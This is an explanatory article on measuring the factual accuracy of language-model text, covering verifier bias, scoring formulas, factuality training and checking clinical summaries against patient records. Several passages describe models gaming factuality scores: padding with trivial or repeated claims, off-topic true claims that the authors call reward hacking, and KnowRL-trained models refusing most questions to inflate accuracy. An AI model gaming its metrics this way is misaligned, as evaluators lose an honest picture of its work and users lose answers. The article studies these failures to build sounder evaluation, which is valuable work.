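The first version gives scores that look the most accurate, but it barely distinguishes the two models. The two full systems have similar balanced accuracy, at 71.3% and 73.4%, yet their scores for the same model differ by 20 points. Errors cancel here in the same way that made FActScore's error rate misleading. Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck 7B were even closer in accuracy on a set of expert questions. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck 7B's figures were nearly the reverse.

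Biased scores can still rank systems correctly. Godbole and Jia compared verifiers' conclusions about pairs of text-generating systems with human labels. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26% of the pairs on average, and MiniCheck 7B about 20%. In these cases, the verifier either missed a statistically significant difference or found one that the human labels didn't show. None of the verifiers reversed a significant difference, but each dataset covered only a few systems.

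Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two language models grading whole answers to biology questions ranked Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 in the wrong order. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but one grader scored it 12.7 points lower and the other 11.5 points lower. Both graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. For the first grader, s − f, which measures this ability, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

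### Correcting the score

If s and f are known, solving the formula for p removes the bias:

p = (m − f)/(s − f)

For Model A this gives (0.685 − 0.10)/0.65 = 0.90, the true value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

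To estimate s and f, people label a sample of claims as true or false, and the evaluator runs the same claims through the whole system, including the search. Then s is the share of true claims that pass, and f is the share of false claims that pass. The labels must record whether each claim is true, not just whether the retrieved passage supports it. Otherwise s won't reflect the true claims that fail because the corpus lacks the evidence or the search misses it. Clinicians often disagree about such labels, which adds an error that the formula ignores.

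The sample also has to come from the same model and kind of topic as the claims being scored. Applying the common-topic value of s to Model B's rarer topics would give (0.6225 − 0.10)/0.65, or about 80%. Model B would then appear 10 points worse than Model A, a larger error than in the raw scores. The same thing happened in Fiedler's biology test, where using one correction for both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit from 12.7 to 33.0 points with one grader and from 11.5 to 21.8 with the other.

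Accurate models make f hard to estimate because they produce few false claims. If 95% of a model's claims are true, someone has to label about 2,000 to find 100 false ones. Godbole and Jia tried the correction on four datasets, using human labels from one system to correct the estimated error rates of the others. The correction reduced the average error in these estimates from 14.4 to 7.2 points on one dataset but increased it on the other three. When the labels came from the most accurate system, which had the fewest false claims, the error on one dataset rose from 4.5 to 65.6 points.

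Verifiers that output a number between 0 and 1 worked better. They normally accept a claim that scores above 0.5, but an evaluator can move this threshold until the estimated error rate matches the human one on the labelled sample. Adjusting the threshold reduced the average error on all four datasets, to between 1.9 and 6.0 points.

The corrected score also has a wide margin of error. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide, but the true accuracy there is close to zero. For Model A, a random sample of 200 claims would include about 180 true and 20 false ones. By their variance formula, the corrected score would have a margin of about ±9 points, even if the system had checked unlimited further claims. The percentage of true claims among those 200 would have a margin of about ±4 points. Both figures assume that the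 claims are independent, but claims from the same answer are not.

Fiedler recommends a method called PPI++, which starts from that human count and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the verifier's score on all the claims and its score on the labelled sample. The fraction is smaller when the verifier is worse, so a poor verifier distorts the estimate less. In the biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

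## Combining verdicts into a score, and how the score can be gamed

Even if every verdict is right, the evaluator still has to combine them into one number. A model's average FActScore can rise without any gain in the model's factual knowledge. This has become a practical problem because researchers now train models to maximise such scores.

### What a plain average rewards

If a model writes a biography with 20 claims and Wikipedia supports 12 of them, the precision is 60%. The model could score higher by keeping only the claims it is most confident in, by repeating those claims in other words, or by adding facts that are true of almost anyone. It could also decline the prompt, because *FActScore* excludes declined prompts from the average.

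The software that Min released deals with short answers by multiplying each answer's precision by a penalty:

penalty = 1 if n > γ, otherwise exp(1 − γ/n)

Here n is the number of claims in the answer and γ is 10 by default, or about two sentences' worth. An answer with five claims keeps 37% of its score, and one with two keeps 2%. Answers with more than ten claims aren't penalized, so a biography with 11 claims is treated the same as one with 60. The software also reports the score without the penalty, and anyone publishing a FActScore should say which of the two they are reporting.

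The penalty does not address refusals. The software can detect them and drop them from the average, but this setting is off by default. When it is off, the splitter may turn an apology into claims, and the refusal then counts as a bad answer. The software's general-purpose test for refusals checks only whether an answer starts with "I'm sorry" or contains "provide more".

### F1@K

A second remedy, F1@K, comes from Wei and colleagues, who introduced it with SAFE. *VERISCORE* (2024) uses it too. For an answer with T claims, S of them supported,

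P = S/T

R = min(1, S/K)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0

K is the number of supported claims needed for a recall of 1. The biography with 12 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.60. If K is 20, its recall and F1@K are also 0.60. Raising K to 40 lowers the same biography's recall to 0.30 and its F1@K to 0.40.

This "recall" compares the number of supported claims with a target number. Any supported claim counts towards the target, whether or not the reader needed it, so the measure differs from checking how many of the facts on a pharmacist's checklist an answer includes.

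The next table applies the three scoring rules to the same biography and to four ways of changing it.

| Answer | Plain precision | With the length penalty | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 12 of 20 claims supported | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Only the 5 safest claims, all supported | 100% | 37% | 0.40 |
| Only the 11 safest claims, all supported | 100% | 100% | 0.71 |
| Original, with 8 supported claims repeated | 71% | 71% | 0.83 |
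| Refusal | Left out | Left out | 0 |

F1@K gives sensible scores to refusals and very short answers, but the repetitive answer gets the highest F1@K score in the table. An answer with eight trivial facts, such as that the subject was born and had parents, would score just as high.

F1@K also encourages guessing, which is a poor incentive for a chatbot that gives medical advice. As long as S is no larger than K, F1@K equals 2S/(T + K). Adding one more claim then raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current F1@K. For example, a model with a score of 0.60 can raise its expected score by adding any claim that is more than 30% likely to be supported.

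K also differs between papers. *VERISCORE* sets K for each subject area to the median number of claims extracted from all the tested models' answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of *supported* claims, which is lower. In both cases, adding a model that writes long answers to the comparison can lower every other model's score. F1@K values from different papers are therefore not comparable unless K is the same.

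Chen and colleagues address a different weakness. None of these formulas distinguishes a claim that the sources contradict from one they don't mention, and none gives more weight to the facts that matter most. Their benchmark, GAMUT, starts from a checklist of what a good answer should contain, sorted into three levels of importance. A language model marks each item as met, partly met, missing or contradicted, and the score for a level is

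s = (M + 0.5P − 2C)/(M + P + S + 2C)

where M, P, S and C are the numbers of items with each mark, in that order. If an answer meets six of ten items and omits four, it scores 0.6. If it contradicts those four instead, it scores −2/14, or −0.14. The final score gives the three levels weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Repeating a fact gains nothing, because each item counts once. The drawback is that someone has to write and check a list for every question, which claim-by-claim scoring was meant to avoid.

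### Filtering out repeated and trivial claims

A biography of Joe Biden that said ten times that he is human would have perfect precision. To address this, *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) filters the claims before verification but keeps the usual score.

Core picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim follows from another and at least a chosen share of the claims follow from the sentences they came from. The first condition removes repetition. For example, it allows only one of the claims that Michael Collins was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11.

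The weights reduce the influence of trivial claims. The evaluator lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A small model estimates how probable each claim is, given those statements. The weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a surprising claim weighs more than an obvious one. Core drops claims that follow directly from the list. The weights also counter hedging. An answer that says a coin landed both heads and tails would normally score half, since one of the two claims must be true. Core keeps the combined statement, which is false, so the answer scores zero.

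To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained two models, Mistral 7B and GPT-2, to write bad answers, some full of obvious facts and others full of repetition. Mistral 7B is a small open model, and GPT-2 is a 2019 model with very little factual knowledge.

| Answers | Biographies, FActScore | With Core | Medical questions, SAFE | With Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 71.3% |
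| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% | 83.6% | 4.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% | 87.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% | 39.5% | 0.1% |

Without the filter, GPT-2's empty answers scored 28 points higher on biographies than Mistral's normal ones. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in ordinary biographies with false ones and then added padding. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but they never outscored the originals when Core was used.

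These models had learned to write padding, so the results show how much padding can inflate the score, but not how often ordinary models pad their answers. The filter may also wrongly remove claims from medical answers. It lowered the score of normal medical answers by 12 points, more than twice its effect on normal answers in any of the other tests. Nobody labelled those claims by hand, so it is unclear whether the removed claims were trivial. In the manual check of MedScore's claims, most of those that Core discarded were valid, which suggests that many of the claims removed here were not trivial.

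### True claims in a misleading order

A filter that checks claims individually cannot detect a falsehood that arises from how they relate to each other. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a woman named Amy who left her violent partner, Mike, and later went out with John. Telling the same events with the outing first suggests that she provoked the violence.

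MontageLie is a test built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a fluent story with the events in the new order. At the easiest of the four difficulty levels, 80–90% of event pairs were in the wrong order, and at the hardest only 5–15% were. People who read 200 of the shuffled stories found that nearly all kept the events intact but changed the meaning.

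The measure was AUC, the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen correct summary above a randomly chosen shuffled one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Evaluator | AUC, easiest level | AUC, hardest level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
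| DoveScore | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore gave high scores to both correct and shuffled summaries. A stronger verifier would not help much, because splitting the text into separate claims removes most of the information about order. A stronger model reading the whole text might do considerably better than GPT-4o-mini.

DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues designed for this problem, separates events from descriptions and checks the order of the events:

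DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported)

Here α is the share of claims that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose an answer has eight events and two descriptions, all supported, but half of the event pairs are in the wrong order. Its precision is 100% and its DoveScore is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2, or 0.6. In the test, DoveScore did far better than FActScore but only one point better than asking the same model about the whole text.

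Plots of novels and television series depend on the order of events, so this test is a worst case for FActScore. But order also matters in medicine. A rash suggests a penicillin allergy if it appears after a dose, but not if it was already there.

### Scores as training rewards

An evaluator who suspects padding can read a few answers to check. Training a model on the score removes that safeguard, because the model produces many kinds of answer and training reinforces whichever score highest.

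*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a study from Meta presented at ICML in 2026, describes two stages of this problem. Rewarding precision alone tends to make answers shorter and less detailed. Adding a reward for detail can produce long, accurate answers that don't address the question. The study therefore combines three terms:

reward = S/(1 + T) + λ₁ log(1 + S) + λ₂ × relevance

The first term is close to precision, and the second rises with the number of supported claims. A language model sets the third by comparing the answer with a reference answer. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

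On biographies, training with this reward raised precision from 25.9% to 47.1%. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking questions on many subjects, precision rose from 60.2% to 79.7%. The number of supported claims per answer also rose, from 30.7 to 36.9, so shorter answers cannot explain the gain in precision there.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the same problem by preparing a checklist of facts for each question before training, penalising overlong or redundant answers, and adding a separate reward for general quality.

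### Reproducing five training methods

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five such methods. They call the Meta method FactGRPO. The method they call FAITH is a training method, not the knowledge-graph system described earlier. They began with each method in its original setting, as far as the released code, data and models allowed.

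| Method | What the training favours | Published result | Result of the reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with higher precision | FActScore 5.6 points above standard training, with no loss of helpfulness | 2.6 points above, but less helpful |
| FactAlign | Answers and sentences that do well under SAFE | F1@100 up 24.8 points | Released model up 2.7 points, retrained model down 2.6 |
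| KnowRL | Correct short answers, then refusals | Accuracy on attempted questions up from 1.9% to 4.6% | Up from 2.0% to 5.7%, with far more refusals |
| FactGRPO | Precision, detail and relevance | Biography precision up from 25.9% to 47.1% | Up from 35.8% to 36.9% after a tenth of the training |
| FAITH | Answers that match what the model seems to know | Precision up 1.2 points | Up 0.3 points |

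None of the five reproduced in full. KnowRL shows how abstention can raise a model's accuracy score, because the table's accuracy figures cover only the questions that the model attempted. The released model declined to answer 93% of 500 questions, up from 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy still rose, from 2.0% (nine of 449 attempted) to 5.7% (two of 35).

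KnowRL's reward helps explain the refusals. A correct answer scores 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. If the model is right with probability p, an attempt scores 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' own training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of the time. In a fifth, which used the paper's settings and its preparatory training stage, the model refused about 0.2% of the time.

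The researchers then applied all five methods to one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and scored the results with VeriScore. They also calculated a second score, which gave no credit for claims that a language model had marked as unrelated to the prompt. The table gives the results for 490 biographies.

| Model | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | F1@20, relevant claims only |
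|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

FAITH has the highest precision, but its biographies are too short to be useful. It was trained on short quiz answers, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to three. On Alpaca-Fact, most of its answers contained no claims. VeriScore gives such answers a precision of zero, so FAITH scored 10.1%. Excluding them would have raised its precision to 78.1%.

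The only other significant improvement was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in the last column, which stopped being significant when the researchers raised K from 20 to 23. On two sets of short questions, no method was significantly more accurate than the untrained model. On one of these sets, TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, FAITH lost about 25 points and FactGRPO lost about 18.

Most of the changes came from the first stage of training, in which the model imitates example answers. The next stage, which used rewards or preferences, changed precision and F1@K by less than three points. It made little difference whether a method rewarded fresh answers during training or used a fixed collection of good and bad ones.

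### True claims about the wrong subject

A FactGRPO model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named three famous garden designers. This response scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision term of the reward. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84 on the same term.

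Both answers come from a run without the relevance term. A second run with the term gave similar results, because the term adds at most 0.1. In both runs, biographies with more off-topic claims received higher rewards.

Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the intended task. They show convincingly that the reward can be hacked, but there is less evidence that the model learned to hack it. Off-topic claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the 36% to 46% they found for models that wrote long answers. The average reward also barely changed during training. The model probably made off-topic claims before this training, and the reward failed to discourage them.

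Off-topic claims can inflate precision even if training does not increase them. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. Before this filtering, FactGRPO had the highest precision on Alpaca-Fact, at 62.4%. Afterward, it tied with KnowRL for the lowest among the models with long answers, at 47.1%.

### Noise larger than the differences between methods

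Amatya and colleagues also tested how much the scores depend on how they are measured. When they ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1@K on biographies from 0.442 to 0.331, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

The choice of evidence had a larger effect. When the researchers rechecked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of a web search, precision fell by about 20 points for the models with long answers, and only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported still passed. FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant.

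Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims both had labelled for support. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so it underestimates precision. If the same rates held for all the biographies, the untrained model's precision would be about 57% instead of 35%. This is a rough estimate, because the sample mixed models and datasets and the calculation ignores the claims they disagreed on.

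The relevance filter was also too strict. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drops of 4 to 15 points are upper limits.

### The case for factuality training

The reproduction was too limited to show that training for factuality fails, and the published gains of about 20 points have not had a fair independent test. The shared comparison, in which almost nothing beat the untrained model, used one small model and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The researchers did not repeat those training runs to see how much the results vary by chance. FactGRPO trained for only 400 steps instead of about 3,700. The original study used 40 high-end processors, and the reproduction used two or three.

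FactAlign's released model provides better evidence that such training can work. Amatya and colleagues scored it alongside its starting model on 190 prompts. The number of claims per answer hardly changed, from 46.0 to 45.2, but unsupported claims fell by 19% and supported ones rose by 6%, which raised precision from 67.5% to 73.0%. The gain in F1@100 persisted when the researchers replaced web search with an archive of Wikipedia. Fewer claims or more refusals cannot explain this result, although the researchers did not check these answers for off-topic claims.

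Their attempt to retrain FactAlign made the scores worse, but they used a smaller model and left out the general-purpose examples included in the original training. The original paper also reported a small loss without those examples. The benefit seems to depend on details of the training data as well as the reward.

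## Checking clinical notes against the patient's record

A language model can draft a hospital discharge summary that is medically plausible but wrong about the patient. For example, a literature search would find many passages that seem to fit the claim "The patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock", but only the notes from that patient's stay show whether it happened. An evaluator therefore checks such claims using the patient's own record as the reference corpus.

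### The record as a reference corpus

Patient records can be very long. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, used 63,878 notes from 68 patients at Stanford Health Care. The median patient had 400 notes, and one had 9,319. The benchmark contains 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting one of these patients. For 63 of the questions, the earliest evidence was more than 180,000 tokens (roughly 135,000 words) back in the record.

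Much of this text is repeated, because clinicians often copy earlier notes into new ones. Ten notes that mention a diagnosis may all go back to one entry and so not be independent confirmations. A single note can also mix findings from the current visit with findings from an old one, which matters because many claims about a patient, such as "The patient is on a ventilator", are true only for a time.

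Records also contain errors. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that notes written by people contain an average of four omissions and at least one error. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) attributes wrong entries to misdiagnosis, miscommunication and the copying of outdated information. When a clinician corrects a mistake in a new note, the old note stays in the record, and a search can still return it. The check may therefore pass a summary that repeats a wrong diagnosis and fail one that corrects it.

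Some true information never reaches the record. A patient new to a hospital may have almost no notes there, and doctors learn things at the bedside that nobody writes down.

### How VeriFact works

Chung and colleagues' system, VeriFact, is unrelated to a general-purpose fact-checker of the same name. They released a preprint in January 2025 and published the final paper in the journal *NEJM AI* that December. They tested it on the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. In the preprint, the system works as follows:

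1. Llama 3.1 70B splits the summary into claims, each a simple sentence with one subject, one relation and one object. In a second version of the system, a program cuts the summary into sentences instead.
2. The same procedure turns every other note in the record into short statements, which the researchers call facts. A database stores each fact with the date and type of its note.
3. For each claim, the program runs a dense search and a search for matching words, merges the results and removes exact duplicates. A reranker then picks the 5 to 50 most relevant facts.
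4. Llama reads the claim and these facts, gives a verdict and explains it. *Supported* means that the record fully backs the claim. *Not Supported* means that the record contradicts the claim or backs only part of it. *Not Addressed* means that the record does not mention it.
5. The program reports the share of claims with each verdict and summarises the reasons.

One summary described a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact checked 30 claims and labelled 27 Supported. It labelled the septic shock claim from the start of this section Not Supported, because nursing notes recorded that staff had intubated him for a procedure. It also rejected the claim that he had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, and found no mention in his record of the vomiting the summary listed as a symptom. A doctor could check these three points instead of rereading the whole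 chart.

The same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. Chung and colleagues gave it different instructions for each task, but a model that misreads an abbreviation while writing may misread it again while checking.

VeriFact uses only notes, but hospitals keep much of their data in tables, such as laboratory results and prescriptions. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) checks claims against such tables. The system identifies the medical terms in a claim, using a knowledge graph to help match them, and translates the claim into a database query that returns the rows needed to judge it. The language model is never given the patient's data. In the paper's tests, the system was more accurate than the five alternatives. A query works better for a claim about a potassium level than for a claim about why a doctor stopped a drug, because the reason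 usually appears only in a note.

### Splitting clinical text

Clinical notes are hard to split into checkable statements because they are full of lists, fragments and instructions. Chung and colleagues found that 19.8% of the sentences from doctors' summaries were not valid statements. Most of these were incomplete or vague, and some were orders or questions. When Llama rewrote the same text as claims, 0.4% of the claims were invalid.

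A claim can be grammatical and still not make sense. One model-written summary listed four tests, including a chest X-ray and an echocardiogram, followed by a statement that they showed no sign of three conditions. The splitter produced the claim "The transthoracic echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis." An echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart, so it cannot show orbital cellulitis, which is an infection around the eye. The claim is trivially true, and no doctor would write it. Four tests and three conditions allow twelve such pairings, and only someone with medical knowledge can tell which ones the summary was meant to convey.

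The choice of splitter matters here, as it does for biographies. The dataset *FactEHR* contains claims that several language models extracted from 2,168 complete notes, covering four types of note from three hospital systems. The claims are used in 987,266 entailment pairs, about 455 per note, for checking whether a note supports an extracted claim. In a review that included clinicians, Google's Gemini produced highly relevant and correct claims, while Llama 3 produced fewer claims and was inconsistent. VeriFact uses a later Llama model to split both the summary and the record, so a poor split can damage the evidence as well as the claim.

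### The clinicians' labels

To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues built a dataset called VeriFact-BHC from the records of 100 patients in MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. It contains two summaries of the same stay for each patient, one by the original doctor and one by Llama. The median length was 334 words for the doctors' summaries and 164 for Llama's. The researchers divided every summary into sentences and, separately, into claims, which gave 13,290 statements in total in the preprint.

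Three clinicians labelled each statement using a searchable copy of the patient's notes. They did not see the summary it came from or know who had written it. The majority label became the consensus. When the three clinicians chose three different labels, two more reviewed the statement, and a third joined them if those two disagreed. The first round took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. All the clinicians were authors of the study.

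The two kinds of summary test different things. Llama wrote its summaries from only the notes in MIMIC-III, which are mainly from intensive care, along with radiology and cardiology reports. The doctors had also read notes from other wards and clinics and had talked to the patient. A statement in a doctor's summary can therefore be correct even if the available record doesn't support it.

The table compares the clinicians with each other, and the best VeriFact results with the consensus. "Two labels" means that Not Supported and Not Addressed count as one label.

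| | Llama's summaries, claims | Llama's summaries, sentences | Doctors' summaries, claims | Doctors' summaries, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two clinicians | 88.5% | 84.7% | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| VeriFact and consensus, three labels | 88.8% | 92.7% | 64.9% | 66.8% |
| VeriFact and consensus, two labels | 89.3% | 92.8% | 79.2% | 78.5% |

The preprint's abstract compares the 92.7% with the 88.5% and suggests that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. This is unfair to the clinicians, because VeriFact's labels are compared with a consensus that has removed many individual mistakes, while each clinician's labels are compared with those of another fallible clinician. Suppose there are only two labels and each clinician is right 94% of the time, independently of the others. Two clinicians will then agree on only about 89% of claims (0.94² + 0.06²). By the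 same reasoning, 84.7% agreement on sentences corresponds to clinicians who are right about 92% of the time. On these rough figures, VeriFact is about as accurate as a clinician on sentences and about five points less accurate on claims.

The researchers also tried 72 combinations of settings and reported the best one for each kind of text, using the same labels to choose the settings and measure the result. This favours VeriFact, though with thousands of statements it probably adds little to the scores.

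Merging the Not Supported and Not Addressed labels raised VeriFact's agreement with clinicians by 12 to 14 points for the doctors' summaries but made little difference for Llama's. VeriFact tended to assign Not Supported where clinicians assigned Not Addressed. In one of its best configurations, it never assigned Not Addressed to a sentence from Llama's summaries.

### Disagreement about unsupported claims

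The clinicians agreed well about supported statements but poorly about the others. The next table covers only statements that at least one of the three clinicians labeled Not Supported. Like Cohen's kappa, Gwet's AC1 corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is the level expected from guessing.

| Statements | Agreement | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's summaries, claims | 34.0% | 0.09 |
| Llama's summaries, sentences | 31.4% | 0.06 |
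| Doctors' summaries, claims | 33.2% | 0.02 |
| Doctors' summaries, sentences | 32.1% | 0.00 |

Three clinicians form three pairs, so if two choose the same label and the third does not, one pair in three agrees, which is 33%. Figures this close to 33% mean that the clinicians rarely chose Not Supported unanimously. Across both kinds of summary, at least one clinician chose it for 3,402 statements, and 478 statements received three different labels. These numbers imply that all three chose Not Supported for about 4% to 8% of the 3,402.

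Part of this comes from how the researchers selected the statements. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, the record supports 950, and each of three clinicians wrongly rejects 5% of the supported claims and correctly rejects 80% of the unsupported ones. Any two of them agree on 89% of the claims, much like the real clinicians. There are 185 claims that at least one clinician rejects, but about 135 of those are supported. Any two clinicians agree on only 43% of the 185, although all three are fairly good at spotting errors.

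The real figure for Llama's claims was 34%, so selection explains much of the low agreement but probably not all of it. Confusion between the two negative labels does not seem to explain the rest, since the pattern remained after the researchers merged the two, according to *AI Verifying AI* (2026), a blog article about the journal version. Some statements are matters of judgment. If a note calls an infection "likely" and the summary states it as a fact, one clinician may accept the claim and another may call it only partly supported.

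### How many errors VeriFact finds

High overall agreement is easy to reach when nearly every claim is supported. The published figures make it possible to estimate how common supported claims were. For two labels, Gwet's coefficient is

AC1 = (A − E)/(1 − E), with E = 2q(1 − q)

A is the observed agreement, E is the agreement expected by chance, and q is the share of Supported labels, averaged over VeriFact and the consensus. VeriFact's best two-label result on Llama's claims had an A of 0.893 and an AC1 of 0.88. These values give an E of 0.108 and a q of about 0.94. Because the published figures are rounded, q could be anywhere from 0.92 to 0.96.

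A program that labelled every claim Supported would therefore match the consensus about as often as VeriFact did, and perhaps more often, without finding any errors.

By the same numbers, VeriFact's F1 on negative claims was at most 0.34. For every 100 claims, VeriFact and the consensus together gave at most about 16 negative labels, and they disagreed about nearly 11 claims. Each disagreement accounts for one negative label, which leaves at most about five. A claim that both labelled negative accounts for two, so there were fewer than three such claims.

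The same calculation gives an F1 of about 0.72 on claims from the doctors' summaries. Overall agreement was ten points lower on these claims, but VeriFact's negative verdicts are more useful there, mainly because far more of the claims lack support in the record. When unsupported claims are rare, even a low rate of rejecting supported claims can produce more false alarms than correct rejections.

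These are estimates from rounded figures, and the clinicians' consensus is least reliable on unsupported claims. A verifier can't score well against labels that three clinicians rarely agree on. But the estimates show why 93% agreement is weak evidence that a system catches errors. A hospital would need to know what share of unsupported claims VeriFact flags and what share of its flags are correct.

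Errors are probably rarer still with current models. Cahoon and colleagues tested a range of models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on 50 questions about patients and found that 99.2% of the facts in the answers were faithful to the record. At that rate, 1,000 facts would include eight errors. A verifier that wrongly rejected 5% of the correct facts would flag about 50 of them. Even if it also caught all eight errors, only about one flag in seven would be real, and a busy doctor might soon stop reading the flags. Missing information was a more serious problem in that study.

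### More facts from the record

The number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's agreement with clinicians more than any other setting. The table gives two-label agreement when the system searched the patient's whole record, reranked the results and listed the facts by date.

| Facts per claim or sentence | Llama's summaries, claims | Llama's summaries, sentences | Doctors' summaries, claims | Doctors' summaries, sentences |
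|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 78.2% | 83.7% | 75.2% | 78.0% |
| 25 | 86.0% | 91.7% | 78.8% | 78.3% |
| 50 | 89.3% | 92.1% | 79.0% | 76.7% |

On Llama's summaries, giving the verifier 50 facts instead of 5 raised agreement by 17 points for claims and 21 for sentences. On the doctors' summaries, the gain was under eight points for claims, and there was no net gain for sentences. A likely reason is that the verifier accepts more statements when it has more facts. Accepting a statement is nearly always right for Llama's summaries but often wrong for the doctors', which contain much more that the record does not support. ElementCheck showed the same effect when it retrieved more search results.

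Searching earlier hospital stays also helped. With 50 facts, three labels and the other settings unchanged, agreement on Llama's claims was 88.8% when the verifier searched the whole record and 83.6% when it searched only the current stay. This is surprising because Llama had written the summaries only from notes of the current stay. Old notes may confirm a patient's medical history in clearer words, or they may give the verifier more reasons to accept a claim.

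Chung and colleagues concluded that the order and dating of the facts made no difference to the verifier, which fits their results for sentences but not for claims. With 50 facts found by the two searches and no reranking, agreement on Llama's claims rose from 83.1% when the facts were listed by relevance to 88.6% when they were listed by date with timestamps. Agreement on sentences rose only from 91.9% to 92.4%. Splitting often removes the date from a claim such as "The patient was extubated", which may explain why dates help more with claims.

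An example from the preprint's appendix shows that a verdict can change with the order of the facts. The claim was that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The search returned seven facts. A nursing note recorded the mix-up. Doctors' notes attributed the confusion to an infection, and one added that his pain medication might have contributed. When the facts were sorted by relevance, the verifier labeled the claim Not Supported and cited the infection. When the same facts were sorted by date, it labeled the claim Supported and cited the nursing note, although that note did not connect the pill to the confusion.

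### The journal version

The final paper changed several of these figures. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset now has 13,070 statements. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that the best agreement with the consensus rose from 92.7% to 93.2%, while the highest agreement between clinicians stayed at 88.5%. VeriFact still did worse on notes written by people.

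The researchers also tested more verifiers, including models from the Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, so the system no longer depended on Llama 3.1 to judge its own summaries. The blog article *AI Verifying AI* gives further details second-hand. The best verifier was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that had learned from DeepSeek's R1 to reason step by step before answering. Within the Llama family, moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters added about 7 points of agreement, and reasoning added 4 to 5. Results were best with 100 retrieved facts, twice the preprint's maximum, but small models did worse when given too many.

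The article also reports that claims worked better as units for the summary, while whole sentences worked better for the record. For example, a sentence in the record might describe a patient who started antibiotics for pneumonia and improved within two days. Splitting that sentence into separate facts removes the links between the drug, the disease and the recovery, so a claim about any of those links has nothing to match.

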